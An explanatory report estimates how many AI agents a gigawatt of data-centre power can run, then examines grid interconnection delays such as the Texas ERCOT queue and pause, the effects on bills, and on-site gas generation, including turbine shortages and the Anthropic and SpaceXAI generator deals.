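The megawatt in that result covers only the processors and their memory. Since these receive about 41% of a site's power, a gigawatt of facility power would support around 37 million DeepSeek agents at 27 watts each. Dividing by 11 to 58 gives 0.7 to 3.4 million frontier agents, a range that includes the 1.8 million of the worked example. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because Li and Bye may have assumed a different response speed. The twentyfold improvement over the H200 is also uncertain, because Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warns that its configurations may leave more room for improvement.

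One agent is also not the same as one worker. At 20 tokens a second, an agent generates 72,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's worth of human work, so an agent that needed as many would take 1.4 to 14 hours at this speed. Operators can run agents faster, but then each chip serves fewer of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027, a leading company would use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a highly advanced AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies could be counted as 1 million workers or, adjusting for speed, as 50 million.

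Similar counts may therefore describe very different amounts of work. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million digital employees for the whole world, almost the same number that Epoch AI gave for OpenAI alone. But according to the post, each one writes code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so their output on those tasks would match that of 68 to 680 million people. The post gives them no such advantage on work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop programs. In one test of this kind of work, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, and steps took longer as the session went on.

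### Cheaper tasks and heavier ones

All these estimates describe one moment, and the energy and money needed for a given task are falling fast. The IEA estimates that energy per task is falling tenfold or more a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

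If energy per hour of work fell tenfold a year, the 560 GW needed for a billion nonstop workers would fall to 56 GW after one year and 5.6 GW after two. A projection by caseymilkweed uses this reasoning. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100e, could supply 8 million hours of work per hour, or about 1% of the work of a billion nonstop workers. If costs fell tenfold a year, that share would rise to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

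Li and Bye later calculated that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, or 3–17% of the projected billion. Adjusting for weekly hours raises this to 14–70%, but the same adjustment would also raise caseymilkweed's percentages. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run 1.9 billion agents, so the projection holds for efficient models but not for the best ones. The fall in cost applies to a fixed level of performance, and many buyers spend the savings on a better model or a harder task.

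The fall in price also overstates the saving in electricity. In the record-holding data centres, computation per watt has improved about 1.4 times a year, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for about an eighth of a 13-fold annual fall in price. The rest must come from other sources, such as smaller models that reach the same score, better use of the chips, cheaper hardware per unit of computation, or lower profit margins. Some of these, such as smaller models, save electricity, but lower margins don't. Emberson and Roodman's benchmarks also consist of problems with clear answers, and there is little evidence that the cost of a whole day's office work has fallen as quickly.

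Meanwhile, the typical task has grown. By the IEA's figures, an agent's request with reasoning uses about 45 times as much energy as a standard one, which would cancel more than a year and a half of efficiency gains at a rate of tenfold a year. Data centres' total electricity consumption still rose by 17% in 2025. AI accounts for only part of that, but its share grew, so efficiency did not reduce AI's electricity use. If energy per task fell tenfold while AI's consumption held steady or rose, the number of tasks of a fixed difficulty must have grown at least tenfold.

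Watts per worker is therefore a poor constant for planning. It will probably fall quickly for any job that AI does today, but it may not fall at all for the newest and most difficult work, because developers use cheaper computation to let models reason longer, check their results and try again.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Agents now use more tokens than people on at least one platform. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens from agents and 1.4 trillion from people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents' use had grown 14-fold since February, when it first passed human use, while people's use had grown 2.8-fold.

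Those 14-fold figures exaggerate the growth in computation. At each step an agent sends the whole history of its session back to the model, and the system can cache its work on the earlier text instead of repeating it. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from caches, which leaves at most 1.1 trillion for the chips to process from scratch. Cached tokens need far less computation, but they take up memory for as long as the session lasts. OpenRouter is also a single platform and may not be typical, and its figures do not show how much anyone paid.

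Supply has grown quickly too, and the capacity to run agents has grown faster than the usual measure of computing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak 8-bit computing, the basis of the H100e, grew only 2.6-fold. The longer trend in computing capacity is steeper than that 2.6-fold rise. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

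Li's index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each session already has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on memory size, memory speed and the connections between chips, as well as arithmetic speed. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 has eight times the modelled capacity of an H200. The report also puts Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, at 73% of the total agent capacity but only 50% of the peak computing. An H100e of newer chips can therefore run many more agents than an H100e of older ones, which weakens any worker count based on H100e.

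The 4.6-fold growth is calculated from specifications. When Epoch AI checked the calculation with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput. The growth rate is unaffected if all chips fall short by the same proportion, but it was closer to threefold if only the Blackwell chips do. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and moving to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, should multiply it by about 2.2.

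Demand for tokens could still outrun this supply. To test this, Epoch AI imagined using all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, to serve a single open model, Kimi K2.6. Its analysts do not expect a shortage to leave ordinary users with worse models, because efficiency is improving fast enough that small, cheap models should soon match today's best. The heaviest users of the newest models have no such substitute, so a shortage would probably affect them first.

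Demand for AI has plenty of room to grow because AI costs much less than human labour. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and about $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But the chips now on order may provide more computing than customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing available by the end of 2027 earned revenue at current prices, developers would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by then, enough to pay for only 4–8% of the computing at current prices.

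This suggests that a shortage of agents in 2026 could turn into a surplus by 2028 if customers are slow to find work for them. It doesn't prove that the chips will be idle, because prices will change and some of the computing would go to training and research anyway.

### What the worker counts leave out

The estimate of half an H100-hour per hour of work covers only tasks that models already solve, and one of the cost comparisons behind it includes only successful runs. If an agent succeeds half the time and failures are easy to spot, each finished task takes two attempts on average, which doubles the power needed per worker from 560 watts to 1,120.

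Failures are often hard to spot, so a person has to check the result. If checking an hour of AI work took six minutes, one person could keep up with ten digital workers. The 1.8 million digital workers that a gigawatt could run would then need 180,000 people checking at all times, and the supply of reviewers might limit automation before the supply of electricity did.

Most jobs also include tasks that AI cannot do. If an AI can do 80% of a job's hours and a person must do the rest, that person can do at most five times as much work. This is one reason AI has so far taken over tasks more often than whole jobs. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

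Adding up workers also assumes that a million of them produce a million times as much as one. Some work, like answering separate customers, divides easily, but research often doesn't because one result determines what to try next. Phil Trammell, an economist writing for Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and combining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. For such work, doubling the number of agents may add much less than doubling their speed or ability.

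The billion knowledge workers in these calculations do not include people whose jobs are mainly physical, such as builders, cleaners and cooks. A data centre can plan a delivery route or design a part, but someone still has to drive the van or run the machine. Robots could do some of this work, but the figure of 560 watts does not include the factories needed to build them or the electricity needed to move them.

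## Why does it take years to connect a gigawatt to the grid?

Connecting a large data centre to the grid often takes years longer than putting up the buildings. Some of that time goes into building lines and substations, and some into waiting for engineers to decide whether the grid can carry the extra load. Interconnection covers both, from the first application to the day the site switches on.

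### Energy, capacity and delivery

A grid that produces plenty of electricity over a year can still be unable to supply a new site. Meeting the site's total yearly demand is usually the easiest part, because power plants that stand idle at night or in mild weather could supply much of it by running longer.

Capacity at the busiest hour is harder to find, because a grid has to produce electricity at the moment people use it. Demand on the main Texas grid reached a record 91,089 MW on 22 July 2026, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). In the second week of October, demand peaked at only 75,099 MW, according to federal data cited in Isaac's *ERCOT Report Card & 765-kV News*. Another gigawatt would have been much easier to serve in October than in July. The type of plant also matters, since wind supplied only 2.6% of the power in that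 October hour, however much it contributes over a year.

A grid with spare generating capacity may still be unable to deliver power to a particular place, because every line, substation and transformer on the way can carry only so much current before it overheats. Strain therefore varies enormously by region. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the data-centre demand it projects for 2030 by each region's generating capacity. The ratio is near 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon, and below 0.10 in Texas and Japan. It is loosely defined, since it seems to mix energy with capacity, and it covers only six companies. Although Texas has a low ratio, its governor stopped new data-centre connections in August 2026 because so many projects had applied.

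### Following one request

A developer who wants 1 GW near Dallas must follow a new procedure for sites of 75 MW or more, set by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. The developer first submits technical models, a schedule for switching on, and proof of a right to the land. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most applicants also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026. For a gigawatt, that is $50 million.

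Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load on it. According to Song and colleagues, they usually take the most power the lines and substations can carry without overheating, subtract what is already promised to others, and check whether the remainder covers the site's maximum demand at the busiest hour of the year. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, and GovTech reports that each change in the queue could invalidate earlier results and force another study. ERCOT now plans to study projects in groups, the first of which it calls Batch Zero.

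Foley & Lardner's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* describes a timetable of about six months for the study, another month for developers to sign agreements, and three more for a final transmission plan. Each developer would learn how much power it could draw in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT has since abandoned this schedule, but even under it, a site that applied in mid-2026 would have waited about a year and a half for its first megawatt and perhaps six years for its last.

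If the existing lines are too small, the utility has to build more, which is often the slowest step. Two companies want to build a 765-kilovolt line nearly 200 miles long through central Texas, a very high voltage suited to moving large amounts of power. Judges recommended against the line because the companies had not shown a need for it. State regulators sent the case back to the judges in September 2026 with more questions, and Isaac, who campaigns against such lines, noted in October that nobody had set a date for a decision.

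Waiting for equipment adds to the delay. Song and colleagues cite IEA figures showing that the average wait for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, as many industries switched to electricity at once. Some developers have finished a data centre and then found that they could not connect it. The last step is testing the live connection, and a fault at that stage can postpone the opening again.

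Total waits differ widely between cities:

| Region | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 1,200 | 1,705 | 10 |
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 10 |
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | 7 |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1,800 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 750 | 998 | 2 |

These figures, compiled by Song and colleagues, suggest that the wait depends more on how much room the local grid has left than on how much developers want to build. Amsterdam has the smallest plans in the table but one of the longest waits. Atlanta and Dallas have the same capacity and plans, but the wait in Atlanta is twice as long. The Dallas figure probably predates the Texas pause.

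### The Texas queue and the pause

By mid-2026, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 438 GW of demand, according to its *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). By the end of July the total was 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of this, or 427 GW, far more than the 240 GW of data-centre capacity that the IEA expects worldwide in 2030. Most of the Texas projects therefore cannot be built this decade, and many were probably never serious.

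ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* explains that joining the old queue took little more than an information form. Speculators therefore signed up without land or financing. A place in the queue was valuable because grid operators traditionally served whoever came first. A developer who needs only one site can also apply in several places and build wherever approval comes soonest. Planners then count the same gigawatt of demand several times and may design power lines for customers who never arrive. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but not in other states.

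The new entry rules cut the queue by more than half. In September, ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 projects totaling 191.8 GW into Batch Zero and excluded 373 totaling over 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Together, the two groups exceed the 474 GW figure, so the counts must differ in date or scope. ERCOT warned that its counts would change.

What remained was still twice the state's record demand. The security deposit may be too small to deter applicants, since $50 million is about 0.13% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a gigawatt of IT power. Under a stricter draft rule, a developer who withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the rest, though National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) predicts that regulators will soften this after objections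 from legislators and industry. The numbers look more realistic at the level of a single utility. Walton's *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (2026) reports that CenterPoint expected about 14 GW of its projects to qualify and its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029.

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue before any more could connect. ERCOT stopped sorting and studying projects. It had planned to run some checks alongside the study but now had to complete them first, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that the pause did not cover approved sites already under construction, off-grid sites that generate their own power, or the parts of Texas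 outside ERCOT's grid.

The audit also asked about water, noise, tax breaks and ownership. Regulators told legislators in August that they had no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary answers, according to Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). By 3 December, developers had responded for 95% of projects but had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers for only six of more than 400, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and discuss it with regulators a week later.

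In September, Abbott added a pause on environmental permits, separate from the one on grid connections. He lifted the permit pause on 13 November, ten days after losing re-election to Gina Hinojosa. One of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The permit pause seems to have stopped little construction. Off the Kuff's blog post *The data center pause is officially over* quotes a Houston Chronicle review which found that building continued at six or more of 14 projects.

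The grid pause has had a clearer effect on timing. ERCOT did not issue the Batch Zero classifications due on 7 August, and it expected its checks to take several months, according to Mondaq. Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. A developer in Batch Zero may therefore have land, money and customers without knowing when it will get an answer.

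Other grid operators have tried to shorten their queues by changing who gets connected first. Britain, Germany and Texas now favour projects that are most ready to build. The Netherlands favours homes, hospitals, schools and defence, which could leave a data centre near the back of the queue even if it is ready to build. Japan's utilities can penalise large customers who keep postponing their final contract.

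### Sudden swings and sudden losses

A gigawatt of AI computing is harder for the grid to serve than a gigawatt of homes, because residents switch things on and off at different times. The IEA has recorded sudden swings in power demand at AI data centres, which could reach 500 MW within a second at a site with 1 GW of IT power. According to Song and colleagues, Alberta's grid operator limits such customers to changes of 10 MW a minute, and Denmark's limits them to 60 MW a minute. At those rates, a 500 MW change would take at least 50 minutes in Alberta and about 8 minutes in Denmark.

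To meet such a limit, an AI site must smooth out its power swings before they reach the grid. Batteries and other energy storage can charge when the chips pause and discharge when they resume. Operators can also schedule the computing so that fewer chips stop at once.

A group of data centres can also disconnect from the grid all at once. On 10 July 2024, a fault on an American transmission line caused six brief voltage dips as automatic switches tried to restore the line. Data centres protect their servers from dips by switching them to batteries, so about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected without warning. *Enhancing Grid Resilience for Giga-Watt Scale Data Centers* (Ghosh and Sadi, 2025) reports that the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz because supply exceeded demand, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by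 switching off equipment that was keeping it high.

The grid kept working that time, but the danger grows as more large sites cluster behind the same lines, since one fault can then remove several gigawatts of demand. When demand drops suddenly, generators speed up and their protection systems may shut them down, which can turn a surplus of power into a shortage.

The simplest remedy is to require sites to stay connected through short disturbances. ERCOT and the operators in Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France do so, according to Song and colleagues. PJM, which serves Virginia, does not, although Virginia has far more data-centre capacity than any other region in the table above.

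Better protection inside the site would also help. Ghosh and Sadi describe a 1 GW campus with half its load in servers and half in cooling and other equipment. If only the servers switch to batteries during a dip, the grid loses 500 MW of load instead of the full gigawatt. To soften the remaining jolt, they propose braking resistors, large metal banks that turn surplus power into heat for less than a second. In their simulation, a generator's output jumped to 1.6 times its rating without a resistor, and a 250 MW resistor reduced the jump. A bigger resistor would give the generator a second jolt when it switched off. The method is cheap and needs no changes to power plants, but these results come from a computer model.

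### Is the shortage in electricity or in delivery?

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an essay in Works in Progress magazine, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. His main evidence is the queue to connect new power plants to the grid. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

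That statistic is about suppliers of electricity, not data centres. It shows that approvals and wires are a bottleneck, as Gillett says. But if new plants spend nearly five years in a queue while demand rises, the delay will eventually leave the country short of generating capacity too.

The insurance broker Howden makes the gap look much wider. Since 2000, power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%, according to its analysis, which Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, describes for Fortune. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one applies to a small part of the system and the other to the whole. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% on that share uses

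*0.19 × 5% ≈ 0.95% of grid capacity,*

which is less than half of the 2% that the grid adds in a year. Run backwards, the same rates put data centres at around 0.1% of capacity in 2000, and growth from so small a base produces impressive percentages without much strain.

The rates become more worrying when they run forwards. If both continued, the share in 2030 would be

*5% × (1.19 ÷ 1.02)⁵ ≈ 10.8%.*

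If data centres can keep growing by 19% a year, their share of electricity use would pass 10.5% around 2030. Their growth would then take up the grid's entire 2% annual expansion, leaving nothing for electric cars, factories or homes. The comparison of the two growth rates is therefore a fair warning about the end of the decade, though it describes 2025 poorly.

Howden also estimates that to stay at 5% of grid capacity, data centres would need to get up to 110 GW, or 58% of their power, from outside the grid by 2030. The two average rates alone give 54%, so the arithmetic is sound. However, data centres don't have to stay at 5%, and Howden considers that much off-grid power unlikely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they could use as much as 12% of American electricity by 2028.

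The evidence from inside the industry favours Gillett on whether a particular substation has spare capacity, which none of these percentages measures. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities had lost the habit of building after about 25 years of little growth in demand. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one or two years developers are counting on.

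### How much would flexible demand help?

If grid capacity is short for only a few hours a year, a data centre that cuts its use in those hours could connect much sooner. Standard connection studies don't account for this because they assume that every site draws its maximum power when the grid is most strained.

Song and colleagues cite an American analysis that found room for 76 GW of new load, about 10% of national peak demand, if demand were flexible enough to cut "0.25% of annual peak demand". The figure makes more sense as 0.25% of the energy the new sites would use in a year, equal to shutting each one down completely for 22 hours. A cut of 0.25% of peak demand would be only about 1.9 GW, far too little to make room for 76 GW.

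The cost of idling seems small. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks for a gigawatt cost about $5.2 billion a year, so 22 idle hours would waste about $13 million, plus any losses from interrupted work. Disrupting service for customers who need immediate answers might be a bigger problem than the expense. A national total also doesn't show whether the lines to a particular site have room, so flexibility helps most where generating capacity is short and least where the lines are full.

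In January 2026, the grid operator PJM announced a scheme called Connect and Manage, which lets large customers connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept cuts to their power supply. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 lets the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, order sites with their own backup generators to draw less power from the grid in an emergency. If ERCOT has to black out some customers, utilities must also cut power to non-critical large sites that connected after 2025.

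### Bills, ballots and moratoria

Data centres can raise household bills by driving up wholesale electricity prices and by requiring new equipment that other customers help pay for. One analysis cited by Song and colleagues estimates that they raised American wholesale prices by 2–6% on average between 2021 and 2025. Local effects can be much larger. Arshad reports that Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated increases of nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area in 2025 and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth.

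Wholesale power makes up only 30–50% of a household bill. If suppliers passed on the full increase, the Dallas figure would add roughly 5–9% to a bill and the national range about 1–3%. Equipment costs add to this. In the four grids that Feng and You studied, data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Others paid the remaining $5.1 billion, and the burden was heaviest on poorer and rural households. These estimates come from a model of what prices would have been without data centres, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact amounts. Rules that charge developers for more of the upgrades, which Senate Bill 6 instructs Texas regulators to write, would address the equipment costs but not the higher wholesale prices.

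Bills are one reason for local opposition, along with water, noise and pollution. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in summer 2026, 61% of American adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. On 3 November, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results overstate national opposition, but those are also the places where developers want to build.

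Governments have begun to act on this. New York started a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* carries a September headline about a vote to pause new applications in Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Near Detroit, a utility suspended one data centre's water supply for 12 months.

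Grid operators abroad have stopped accepting new applications when they ran out of capacity. Song and colleagues list Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands as accepting none. Ireland and Britain have ended similar pauses, and Ireland now requires large new data centres to bring their own generating capacity, on or near the site.

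## Can data centres supply their own power?

Data centres can generate their own electricity, and most that do burn natural gas. American data centres had about 2 GW of such generation running in August 2026, most of it at SpaceXAI's sites, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview reported in Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but developers pay the extra because a grid connection can take years and a data centre earns nothing until it has power.

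Many sites run on their own generators until they can connect to the grid. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe plans to keep the gas turbines at campuses in Memphis and Abilene as backup after that. Other developers plan to stay off the grid permanently. Arshad reports that some American states now require data centres to bring their own power.

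### The available equipment

In a gas turbine, fuel burns in compressed air and the hot gas spins a shaft. The small turbines that suit data centres are either adapted jet engines or simpler industrial machines. Piston engines work like those in cars, although an 11 MW model can be 14 metres long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Pandey and colleagues gave these estimates at the end of 2025:

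| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time from order | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbine | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Piston engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks (small) to 10 months (large) |
| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks |

Piston engines are easier to get than turbines because they run cooler and need fewer exotic alloys. But a 2 GW plant would need at least 400 engines of 5 MW, and if each needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, the crew would carry out about 1,750 services a year. Fuel cells emit carbon dioxide but very little other pollution, so permits are easier to get. However, their cell stacks last only five or six years, and the largest fuel cell plants running at the end of 2025 produced only tens of megawatts.

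Large power plants can use fuel more efficiently than smaller generators. A combined-cycle plant boils water with the exhaust heat from a gas turbine and runs a second turbine on the steam. Together, the two turbines can turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The plant takes about two years to assemble after the gas turbine arrives, so some developers run smaller generators until it is ready.

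Solar panels with batteries take about 24 months to install, including permits, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). They need no fuel, but they require a lot of equipment because the site has to run through the night and long cloudy spells. One of the study's designs, for a 65 MW site in southern California, has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of batteries that can run for four hours at full output.

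Nuclear reactors run day and night but will add little new power this decade. A technology company that contracts with a working reactor secures electricity for itself without adding any to the system, and only a few idle reactors could restart. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, IEA, 2026) shows that technology companies have also signed agreements, some of them conditional, for small modular reactors, a new design that factories would build in parts. Pandey and colleagues expected nuclear projects to bring little new power before about 2029.

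### Why on-site gas needs spare machines

The American grid has delivered power 99.93% of the time over the past decade, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. It is this reliable because it has thousands of generators, so when one fails, others can replace its output. A data centre with its own plant needs its own spare generators for breakdowns and overhauls, and the IEA calculates that this takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the site's demand.

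Pandey and colleagues consider a site that needs 200 MW. With 11 MW engines, it would install 26, for a total of 286 MW, or 43% more than it needs. Normally 23 would run at about 80% of full output. If one failed, the other 22 would increase their output slightly. The three idle engines would allow for maintenance. With 30 MW turbines, the site would install nine, an excess of 35%. In a hot climate it might need 10 or 11, an excess of 50–65%, because turbines lose power when the air is warm and thin.

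Larger turbines need proportionally more backup. If a single turbine powered the whole site, full backup would require a second one, or 100% excess capacity. This extra capacity partly offsets the fuel savings of large turbines.

Published overbuild figures are not always comparable. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, plans 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, 64% more. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of that gap to cooling and other site loads on the hottest days, and only 10–17% to spare machines. A site that only trains models can tolerate more interruptions, so it needs fewer spares.

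Turbines or engines cost about $1,950–3,400 per kilowatt of demand, including the IEA's overbuild. The Californian solar design would cost roughly $15,000 per kilowatt of demand, using Newkirk and colleagues' figure of $2,275 per kilowatt of panels with storage. Solar then has almost no running costs, whereas a gas plant's owner is exposed to fuel prices for decades. TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines* cites analysts who expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030. In Newkirk's model, a $1 rise in the price of gas per million British thermal units adds about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at a small turbine plant. Tripling the study's Colorado gas price of $7.70 would add about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

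### The shortage of turbines

Overbuilding uses up machines that are already scarce. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that orders have since passed 100 GW, while factory capacity is 60–70 GW. It puts average American delivery times at six years. The long waits apply mainly to large turbines. The IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily faster than connecting to the grid for data centres at scale.

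Blades are the hardest part of a turbine to make. They must withstand extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers grow them as single crystals of nickel alloy. Four companies make most of the West's supply, for both aircraft and power plants. Some blades take 60 to 90 weeks. The alloys use yttrium, which China has placed under export controls.

Turbine manufacturers could build more factories, but past booms have made them cautious. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and between 2017 and 2022 its annual output at times fell below 10 GW. Its successor, GE Vernova, has promised 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Siemens Energy plans to expand from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030. The companies that cast the turbine blades are much smaller than their customers, and a collapse in demand would hurt them most.

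### Colossus 2 and Anthropic's generators

SpaceXAI showed that a large cluster can start quickly without the grid. For its first Memphis site, it rented truck-mounted turbines and engines instead of waiting for new ones. At Colossus 2, it put much of the generation across the state line in Mississippi, where permits came sooner than in Tennessee. The turbines for Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of IT power by June 2026. Large Tesla batteries absorb sudden swings in the chips' power demand.

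Musk's companies have since moved into the equipment business. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 SpaceX bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted generators, and that plans to make turbine blades in-house became public in August. SpaceXAI also installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi that can together produce up to 400 MW.

Anthropic reportedly took over another company's place in the queue for generators. In late September 2026, it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators that OnePWR Solutions, a Texan supplier, had on order, according to a Financial Times report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal*. Both companies declined to comment to the newspaper, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers,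 FT reports*.

The machines are probably piston engines, although several headlines call them turbines. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, calls them gas engines, and Caterpillar makes both turbines and piston engines. If they are piston engines, the deal did not save Anthropic six years, since new ones take 15–24 months to get. BTW Media's *Caterpillar to supply 2GW of gas power for US AI data centre* describes another large order, to be delivered to a campus in West Virginia in 2026 and 2027.

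The price of $2,000 per kilowatt, which includes help with installation, is at the top of Pandey's range for engines. If generating capacity has to exceed a site's needs by 30–70%, 1.7 GW could supply a site that needs 1.0–1.3 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, that site would have 0.7–0.9 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, and the generators would add 10–13% to that.

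### Pollution and permits

On-site gas plants usually pollute more per unit of electricity than large ones because they tend to use simple turbines, which burn 1.5 to 1.8 times as much gas as combined-cycle plants for the same output. Gas plants also emit fine particles, nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, which harm people living nearby.

Cleanview identified about 60 planned American data centres that would have a combined 97 GW of their own generation. AFP estimates that their power plants would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, even on very conservative assumptions. The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including the power plants that supply them, to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless most of the 97 GW is never built or seldom runs.

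The main legal disputes are over permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued SpaceXAI, alleging that it operates turbines in Mississippi unlawfully. A lawyer at Earthjustice, which helps represent the NAACP, fears that losing the case would encourage data centres across the country to run turbines in the same way. The Southern Environmental Law Center is separately challenging the site's emissions permits. Even without a lawsuit, getting an air permit can take a year or more in Texas, one of the faster states, and this delay offsets much of the time saved by quick installation.

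### How much of the planned gas will run by 2030?

In August 2026, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of planned American gas capacity that would power data centres directly, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025 (Down To Earth, *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, 2026). The 189 GW is half of all the gas capacity in development nationwide, which totals 378 GW (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). BloombergNEF counts a similar amount, with 165 GW in the United States and 181 GW worldwide (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026). But the IEA expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

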